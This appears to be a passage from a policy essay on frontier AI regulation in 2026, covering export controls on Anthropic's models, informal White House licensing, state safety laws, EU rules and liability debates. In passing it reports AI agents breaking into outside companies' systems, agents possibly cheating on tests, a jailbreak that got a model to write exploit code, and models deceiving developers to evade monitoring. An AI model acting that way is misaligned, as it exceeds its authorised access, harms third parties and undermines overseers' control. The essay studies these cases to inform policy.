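Howard accepts that other forces also favour large companies. Google has more data than anyone else, makes its own chips and runs its own data centres, and any company with a strong model can use it to build the next one. Perault also concedes that startups already struggle to get computing power and talent. In 2023 Howard put the price of joining the leaders at about $100 million. OpenAI expected to spend 500 times that on computing in 2026. Compared with spending on that scale, even very expensive safety rules would have little effect on whether a sixth American company reaches the frontier.

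Compliance costs could matter a great deal to companies behind the frontier, which build cheaper models and may be the most likely source of future competition. Size thresholds are the obvious remedy. If a law covered only developers that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, a $10 million compliance bill would take at most 1 per cent of that spending. A growing company might hold its spending just below the threshold, but it would give up a lot of research to avoid a small compliance burden. If the law also imposed licensing, the incentive to stay below the threshold would be much greater.

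A threshold that exempts small companies doesn't answer two parts of the objection. It doesn't give those companies a say when officials and large companies write the rules, which may apply to them if they grow. It also doesn't help small companies that buy access to frontier models, because they don't develop the models themselves. If the government and a developer choose who gets a powerful model first, a security startup outside the chosen group has to compete with firms that have it.

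### The events of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. Trump gave officials 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Officials had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, under which a developer could give the government a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to select those partners.

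Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that press reports misread this timetable. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they may have it before the public does. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner, but it states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards.

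On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser write in Lawfare that the order was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

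The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later traced it to the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found, which got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and every model it tested could write the exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and the government published no evidence to check it against. If the result is right, the order took an American model away from its users while a Chinese model with the same ability remained available.

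Anthropic also warned that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all frontier releases. That seems roughly right, since AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6.

On 25 June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI had been showing the government the model for a month and had expected it might have to stagger the launch, but not that officials would approve each customer. About 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In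 its announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, and added that such a process should not become the long-term default.

On the same day, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fable 5 stayed off (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research.

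### Licensing by another name

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. On 4 August they discussed it at the White House with companies that included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy.

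Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October. The analysis lists several open questions, including which models the framework covers, who is allowed to see the framework, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner had made the case at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that the steps add up to a licensing regime even though no single step created one. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a company can hardly treat a request from the White House as optional. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, the kind of phrase people use for a permit. The Center for American Progress is progressive, but the right-leaning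 Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion by 26 June.

The label fits GPT-5.6 better than Fable 5, since Anthropic released Fable 5 without permission and lost it afterwards. The delays were also short, at nearly three weeks for Fable 5 and 12 days for GPT-5.6. But a normal licensing system has published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal, and this one has none that the public can see. The order's disclaimer offers little protection because it limits only what that section authorises, and the Commerce Department acted through export controls. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government.

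Officials could use such a power for ends that have nothing to do with safety. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out its Democratic counterpart, or who holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. The Center acknowledges that the actual action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and when officials give no reasons, outsiders can't tell whether they acted for security or in retaliation.

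Just Security expects the large companies to benefit too. Leading firms that are confident of their access to the White House may prefer private bargaining to a law, because they can shape the bargain and keep competitors out of it. The events of June only partly support this, since the first company to suffer was one of the largest, and both Anthropic and OpenAI objected. Still, both companies ended up with closer ties to the officials designing the framework. By October, the White House and some leading companies had also released a voluntary joint commitment, which Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed as a path towards self-regulation.

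### What published rules could change

The government did all this without a law on frontier models. It had export controls and a company that could switch off its own product, so it would keep this power even if legislators refused to place obligations on developers.

A statute could limit the government's power to block models. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under such a law, the June letter would have had to identify the flaw and the standard it breached. Anthropic could have presented its comparison with other models to a judge within days, and Fable 5 might have kept running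 or been shut down for a stated reason. The tests themselves could stay secret, as long as the government published the standard and the procedure. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building free-speech protections into any licensing of weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

Just Security raises a fair concern that a mandatory system could make the leading companies' privileges permanent. Congress could reduce that risk by hearing from smaller developers and customers when it writes the rules. It would also have to bar officials from using export controls to get around the new process, or the informal pressure would continue alongside it.

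### Which duties carry the costs

The duties on developers differ greatly in how much they burden small companies and how much power they give officials.

| Duty | Burden on a small developer | Power it gives officials |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model | Low | Very little |
| Report serious incidents | Low, unless it has many | Little |
| Protect whistleblowers | Low | Little |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | High for a startup, modest above a $1 billion threshold | Little, unless the results decide release |
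| Admit outside auditors | High for a startup, modest above the threshold | Some, if officials choose the auditors |
| Give the government early access | Moderate, mostly staff time and delay | Considerable, if officials also choose the first users |
| Get a licence before release | High | The most |

Even sharp critics accept some of the lighter duties. Howard supports rules that make developers explain how they built their models and datasets, and compares these disclosures to nutrition labels. Disclosure also narrows the gap that worries him most, the one between insiders and everyone else.

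Early access is the hardest case because it combines testing a model before release with choosing which companies may buy it first, and a law could separate the two. Officials need the model before release to test it and warn the operators of hospitals and power grids, but they don't need to choose its first customers. A law could give them the 30 days of early access and leave the choice of customers to the developer, unless officials could show under a published standard that a wider release would be dangerous.

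## What laws and pledges now ask of frontier developers

The White House has kept its framework private, but the rules adopted by three American states and the European Union are public. California's SB 53 (2025), the successor to the vetoed SB 1047, has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it closely tracks the other two laws, and whole paragraphs are identical. The EU's main duties are in Article 55 of its AI Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*.

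| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audit in January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Training computation | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated by the Commission |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No, but officials can test models |
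| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Who seeks or imposes it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Can victims sue under the law? | No | No | No | No |

The states reserve their heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about their models, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But only large developers can be fined for breaking these duties, so a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could ignore them without being fined under any of the three laws.

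### Which harms the states have in mind

The three state laws share a definition of catastrophic risk that closely follows the capability argument. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control.

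The oversight condition leaves a gap. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack might not count, because humans were supervising the model. The definition fits the accidents of 2026, in which models attacked real systems on their own, better than ordinary criminal use of a model that is good at hacking.

The laws also test for marginal risk by excluding information that people can already find in much the same form, unless the only other source is another foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous answers by showing that a competitor's model gives them too, an argument Anthropic made when the government forced it to withdraw Fable 5 in June. The drawback is that a developer may have to guard against something that any criminal can get from a free Chinese model.

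### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains which of a model's abilities it would consider dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Large developers in California must write one, publish it, follow it and review it every year. It must cover ten subjects, including safeguards, security, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of internal deployment. New York and Illinois list the same ten subjects.

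The information argument supports requiring a company to publish its framework, while the further duty to follow it rests on the capability and least-cost arguments. Under all three state laws, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which makes the commitments in it legally binding.

The weakness is that the company also decides how much to promise. A court can tell whether a company kept a promise not to release a model that scores above 60 per cent on a particular virology test, but almost nothing would breach a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards". The law therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to make frameworks vaguer. New York may be able to resist this, because its law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement it. California's law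 requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject.

A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If Anthropic's narrower definition of its threshold for new biological weapons counted as a material change, the company would have to explain it publicly, but no state official could make it restore the old definition.

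The EU gives officials more say over whether a company's precautions are good enough. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, and can show they have done so by following an approved code of practice. According to the AI Act guide *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither the code nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

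### Reports at release

A frontier developer in any of the three states must publish a short report by the time it deploys a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, much like the short list that a16z accepts. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies can use the system cards they already publish to meet these requirements if the cards contain this information. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which should make it easier to compare companies.

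This is the most direct application of the information argument, and the laws partly address companies' financial incentive to withhold information. A company can't leave a bad result out of its report just because publishing it would reduce sales. It may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

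A release to selected customers generally counts as deployment. If a developer gave a new frontier model to chosen partners first, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, the report would be due then, not at the public launch. Giving a model to outsiders mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deployment.

The compute threshold probably does more to limit what the public learns. According to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. If he counted computation as the state laws do, including later rounds of training, the laws did not require a report on those models. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition, but the legislature would have to make the change.

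EU law requires developers to give more of the information to people who can act on it directly. Developers must prepare technical documentation for regulators and separate documentation for businesses that build on their models (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. A hospital choosing a model would find the documentation for businesses more useful than a list of supported languages.

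### Incident reports

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and that period can start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. In all three states, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

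The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. The three laws recognise four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

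OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so it would be reportable only if it fit the last description. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents were cheating on a test rather than deceiving the company, or that the episode didn't show a higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's break-ins fit even less well, because its models mostly mistook the real systems for a simulation. These laws may therefore not require anyone to report the incidents that best support a reporting duty.

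The treatment of stolen weights is harder to defend. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, this part of the definition would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody had been hurt, even though the report would be most useful to a government before then.

A 2026 comparison of SB 53 with the EU's rules by Gomez and colleagues, summarised by Schwab and colleagues, found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count. It also found no way to escalate a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible. METR's 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions are the kind of evidence that goes unreported as a result, since each may look trivial on its own.

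Both the information argument and the argument from harm before release support incident reports, and the state forms include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. But the reports go to officials, who must keep them confidential or may pass them to other parts of government. None of the three laws requires the developer to notify the company that was attacked by its model.

### Internal use and whistleblowers

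Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. This duty is based on the argument that models can cause harm before release. It is the most novel part of the state laws because it gives officials some information about models that nobody outside the company can use. The summaries are exempt from public records requests.

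The laws don't require the summary to cover how much of the company's research its models carry out or which internal systems they can reach, so officials might not notice that research was speeding up. California also lets the developer choose a different "reasonable" schedule, while New York's office must agree to any change.

The EU requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. But these duties fall on companies that put models on the European market, so it is less clear how they apply to a model that a company keeps entirely to itself.

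Whistleblower protection follows from the information argument. California forbids developers from punishing or silencing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees can sue over retaliation. If an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Illinois has similar protections but leaves lawsuits to its general whistleblower law. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, while the EU applies its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act.

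The protection in California and Illinois covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found a problem would have to rely on general employment law. It covers reports to officials and superiors, but not to journalists. These sections would probably have given little help to the OpenAI employees who told Reuters about the German wiki if OpenAI had punished them.

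### Security and testing

On security, the states require only that the framework describe how the company protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity. The European duty fits the argument from theft better, because describing weak security does not prevent theft. But the Commission has a lot of room to decide what "adequate" means, and neither approach specifies how strong the protection should be against a hostile state.

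The rules on testing follow the same pattern. State law requires a large developer to explain how it defines and assesses dangerous capabilities, and to follow its own method. The EU requires developers to evaluate models with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and to document adversarial testing (red teaming). The argument for regulating models by their capabilities supports the EU's approach, because a developer that chooses its own test can choose one that understates what the model can do. A developer in California could set a small token budget for its tests, disclose this in its framework, and comply with the law while missing much of the model's hacking ability.

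Few other governments have gone as far as the EU. Schwab and colleagues found that no other jurisdiction among the twenty they studied imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they recorded were in binding law. These jurisdictions host no frontier developer, which may explain why they prefer observing models to regulating the companies that build them.

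### Outside audits

Only Illinois requires an outside audit. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its framework and met its reporting duties. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything published under the act, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

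The information argument supports showing the records to someone outside the company, and the chokepoint argument explains why yearly audits are practical. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay until 2028 gives the field time to build the expertise. The field may need that time, since no healthy market for independent verification exists today, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

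ARI also distinguishes between checking that a company follows its framework and checking that the framework is good enough. The Illinois audit checks only compliance, so an auditor could truthfully certify that a company had followed its framework even if the framework allowed it to release almost anything. The audit is still worth having because it could catch a company that skipped its own tests or left its monitoring off, but it can't replace a judgement about what the tests should be.

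### Fines and enforcement so far

According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, New York's original bill allowed fines of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, before the legislature cut these to $1 million and $3 million. In the EU, a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The state fines are too small to make a company delay a valuable model, though the publicity of a lawsuit may worry it more.

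Victims can't sue for a breach of any of the three state laws. But none of these laws changes existing rights, so someone harmed by a model can still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

In New York and Illinois, a large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a statement of who owns the company and whom to contact, and paying a share of the cost of running the law. This gives regulators some money and a list of companies to watch. The requirement resembles a licence, but officials don't assess the model, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

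It is too early to tell how well any of this works. New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect. Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of incidents, and the state's Attorney General must publish anonymised summaries of whistleblower reports. A summary with no incidents could mean that nothing serious happened or that the law defines incidents too narrowly. Given the events of 2026, the second explanation would be more plausible.

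In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues treat SB 53 more as a way to gather evidence than as a finished system of control. Acting too early could entrench bad rules, and waiting could leave people exposed, so the law lets companies design their own precautions and lets officials check them. A year after the law passed, the report lists basic questions of implementation that remain open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It also concludes that California must expand its capacity for evaluation and ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents. Few people can do this work. One of the report's writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, another is at Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

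The EU has supervised developers but has little experience of punishing them. For the first year, the European Commission's AI Office held what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with companies about how they assess and reduce risks. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office gained the power on 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to models, order changes and impose fines. The Commission still prefers dialogue, which may fix problems faster than a lawsuit would, but the AI Act requires officials to keep the information confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies have improved. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The Commission has yet to show that it would fine a large American company over a risk that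 hasn't materialised.

The state laws may not last in their present form either. According to IAPP, a White House order is meant to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. Each state would let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, though Illinois would accept one only if it also required independent audits.

### Promises without penalties

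At the federal level, frontier developers have mostly made promises. On 29 September 2026, the White House and some leading developers released the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which includes no penalty for a company that breaks it. On the same day, opponents blocked a bill for federal review of frontier models.

Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono calls the commitment "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but accepts that it leaves questions unanswered. There is a good case for this view, because companies can revise a voluntary standard in weeks, while the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold has been out of date for some time and is still law in three states. Companies also invented the safety framework. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already made such documents an industry practice, so the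 law mostly copied what they were doing.

Some voluntary measures go well beyond the statutes. No state law would have required Anthropic to search its old test runs for break-ins or to let METR's staff work inside the company. OpenAI's published reports of concerning behaviour cover episodes that might never meet the legal definition of an incident. A rigid law could discourage such openness if companies started to treat the legal minimum as enough.

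But these examples come from companies that chose to act, often after an embarrassing incident. The passage of SB 53 that credits the developers with inventing frameworks also says that not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. ARI objects that a developer can revise its own commitments whenever it likes. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not.

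Competition makes voluntary safety pledges hard to keep. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a three-month pause would cost a company $2 billion if its rivals carried on and took its customers, but only $500 million if they all paused. If the company valued the added safety at $1 billion, it would pause if its rivals did, but not alone. A joint pledge helps only if each company expects the others to keep it, and without penalties or inspections, each has reason to doubt that they will. A company that breaks its pledge under these conditions may be acting reasonably, which is an argument for a rule that binds all of them.

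The existing state laws wouldn't supply one. SB 53 had already taken effect when Anthropic made its change. It prevents a developer from quietly ignoring a promise in its framework, but allows the developer to weaken or withdraw that promise if it publishes the new version and gives a reason.

ARI would have a federal regulator set minimum standards for frameworks and never let them fall below a level already reached. Government examiners would supervise the companies continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. In an emergency, officials could halt a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they went to court. Under that limit, the government would have had to go to court within three days to keep its June order in force.

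The rule that standards may never fall is the riskiest part of the plan. It would stop companies from abandoning precautions under competitive pressure, but it could also lock in a precaution that proves useless. ARI would allow looser technical requirements if safety did not suffer, and the scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Whether that is flexible enough depends on how well the regulator can measure safety, and the tests it would rely on still measure it poorly.

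## The case for transparency duties without new liability

If the available tests still measure safety poorly, a government may do best for now to require developers to disclose what they know, and to leave compensation to existing law. Proponents accept the information argument but deny that it justifies new liability, because the case for making a company pay for harm depends on several premises that the case for disclosure does not.

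Suppose criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers. Enforcing a disclosure law requires establishing only whether the developer published its test results and reported what it knew. Before a court could fairly make the developer pay damages, it would need to know which model the criminals used, and whether better safeguards would have stopped them or just led them to use another model. It would also have to decide what a careful developer would have done, which is difficult because the leading companies' safeguards differ greatly. Finally, it would have to find the developer enough at fault to share damages that the criminals would otherwise owe alone.

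Mistakes in disclosure rules also do less harm than mistakes in liability rulings. If a legislature requires a useless document, companies waste some staff time until it repeals the rule. But a mistaken judgment for billions of dollars could ruin a company, and other courts might follow it.

### How California dropped liability

California's legislature first tried a heavier approach. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If a breach of the bill injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state's Attorney General could have sued for damages and for a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training computation, or 30 per cent for a later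 breach. For a training run that cost $140 million, the maximum penalties would have been $14 million and $42 million.

This standard was close to negligence. A developer that took reasonable care and followed the bill's other rules would have owed nothing under it, even if its model did harm. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, judges were to consider how good its safety protocol was, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

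Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after what San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* calls "ferocious pushback by industry". In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) did not include liability among his reasons, and he even called for "severe consequences for bad actors". He objected that rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The bill would also have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic uses, and Newsom thought it lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

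Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, which became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The group reasoned that a government that acts early, on little evidence, may make useless or unnecessary rules, but one that waits for strong evidence may be too late to prevent the harm. It therefore recommended starting with policies that produce evidence, such as published safety practices, outside testing and reports of harm. It did not recommend a liability rule.

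This "trust but verify" approach goes beyond having companies publish documents. The group wanted outsiders to check companies' claims. It also wanted legal protection for researchers who probe models for flaws, because many companies' terms of service allow them to ban such researchers. The group accepted forecasts and simulations as evidence, so that officials would not have to wait for a disaster before acting.

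The group did not say how much evidence would justify going further. In June 2025 it counted AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks among the risks for which evidence was growing but still unclear. Models have since broken into several real companies, so the evidence that hacking is a real danger is now much stronger. But a court deciding whether a developer was careless would also need evidence about which precautions work.

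Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, turned many of the group's recommendations into SB 53. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, one of Wiener's messages announcing the new version ended with "No liability". The new version also left out much else that had been in SB 1047.

| SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Write a safety framework and follow it |
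| Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Dropped |
| Be able to shut the model down | Dropped |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Dropped |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, under a narrower definition |
| Cloud companies check who their largest customers are | Dropped |
| A state board oversees changes to the rules | A state department advises the legislature |
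| Damages, and penalties tied to training cost | Fines of up to $1 million |

Legislators also weakened the bill's disclosure duties. The July 2025 version would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights and any loss of control that damaged property, and to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A committee amendment added outside audits from 2030. By September, the committee reported, legislators had removed the audits to meet opponents' concerns, narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and made the internal assessments confidential. Under the July wording, OpenAI might well have had to report the Hugging Face breach.

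The reasons Newsom gave for his veto don't explain these changes well. SB 53 still singles out developers by training computation and size, which was his main objection, and he had not mentioned most of the duties that were dropped. Industry opposition seems to explain the changes better. California therefore adopted less than the experts had recommended, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described enforcement without audits as more "trust" than "verify".

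### Ball and a16z

Dean Ball, who with Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models, defends a version that relies on the common law, the rules judges build up case by case. His proposed federal law, in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, would require companies that spend heavily on AI research to disclose how they test for and reduce severe risks. Companies with many users would also have to publish a "model specification", which sets out how they intend a model to behave, and explain what they change for children. For three years, states could not pass certain kinds of AI law, including their own disclosure rules.

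Ball's spending test would cover even Safe Superintelligence, which spends large sums on research but plans to release nothing until it has built a superintelligent system.

Ball thinks new laws on accountability are unnecessary because people harmed by AI can already sue. In an earlier Hyperdimensional essay, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he was more worried that courts would apply the common law harshly, and considered protecting companies that met industry standards. He also doubted that liability does much to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to put such extreme losses out of their minds. He has since changed his position on the common law, but that doubt is still a problem for his later proposal. If the threat of lawsuits barely affects how companies treat catastrophic risk, the proposal relies almost entirely on disclosure to prevent the harms that matter most.

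a16z would require only its short list of "AI model facts", such as a model's release date, intended uses and languages, and would exempt less powerful models even from this. It argues that longer lists burden startups and may violate the US Constitution, since courts are readier to accept compulsory statements that are factual, uncontroversial and easy to produce.

The legal point is reasonable, but this list would fill almost none of the gaps that the information argument is about, because a developer could answer every question truthfully without revealing that its model breaks into banks.

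a16z would also reduce the liability that developers face today. Under its presumption of user liability, a court would start by assuming that whoever prompted an unlawful output is responsible for it. The victim could overcome this assumption by showing that the fault clearly lay with the developer, for instance because it had intentionally designed the product for wrongdoing. a16z would also have lawmakers consider capping damages and barring claims a set number of years after a product's release.

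Under a16z's proposal, courts would make each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. If a judge put 80 per cent of the blame on a criminal nobody could find and 20 per cent on the developer, a victim who had lost $10 million would recover $2 million. Ball's claim that existing law is good enough can't support this proposal, because the proposal would change that law in developers' favour.

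### Crimes that other people commit

The most intuitive argument against new liability is that someone other than the developer does the harm. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write scam letters, the developer built the tool, but the fraudster chose to use it to deceive the victim. a16z argues that punishing the fraudster addresses the wrongdoing directly.

This is a good reason not to make developers liable for every misuse, but it is weaker when a precaution should have prevented the misuse. A company that discovers its model can attack power grids and releases it without safeguards can hardly disclaim responsibility for the first such attack. SB 1047 covered harm that a model "materially enabled", but not harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, so the developer of a model that wrote ordinary letters would have faced little risk of liability for them.

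The argument doesn't apply when no user has done anything wrong. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a customer's involvement. Ball's earlier essay describes another case, where an attack hidden in a message makes a firm's AI system cost a third party money. The firm could not have foreseen the attack, and the third party has no contract with anyone involved. If the developer can never be responsible, the third party may have nobody to sue.

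The problem of tracing a harm to one model is harder to answer. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace a model's actions back to that model. That might work for a model running on the developer's own servers, where there are records, but it would rarely work for a copy running on a criminal's computer.

### Benefits that developers don't collect

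Developers of a general tool receive only part of the benefit it creates, so making them pay for all the harm could stop them from offering a tool that does more good than harm. a16z makes a similar argument, warning that fear of liability would lead companies to block useful requests or keep products off the market.

Suppose that, for each user, a model creates $100 of benefit, of which the developer keeps $20, and does $30 of harm to other people. Releasing it would produce a net benefit of $70 per user. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $10 per user, so it would not release the model.

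That is a serious objection to strict liability but a much weaker one to negligence. Suppose a $5 precaution cuts the harm to $20, and no further precaution is worth its cost. A developer that takes it has been careful, owes nothing, and keeps $15. Even if the developer feared that courts would wrongly find it careless, it would still expect to profit unless it thought the chance of paying the remaining $20 was above three in four. Investors may fear a single ruinous verdict more than this average suggests, which is a reason for clear standards and perhaps for caps on liability. But makers of ladders and medicines don't collect all the benefits of their products either, and they still pay when their carelessness injures someone.

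### Small companies and open-weight models

a16z fears a "liability cartel", in which the risk of lawsuits leaves the market to the few firms that can survive years of litigation.

A size threshold answers most of this. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* pointed out that, apart from some whistleblower protections, the bill did not apply to anyone training a model for less than $100 million, and that only another law could change this. The bill's standard of reasonable care was also already the default in common law. A threshold in a new statute wouldn't protect startups from ordinary negligence claims, though, and a16z's proposals to let judges dismiss weak cases early have some merit against such claims.

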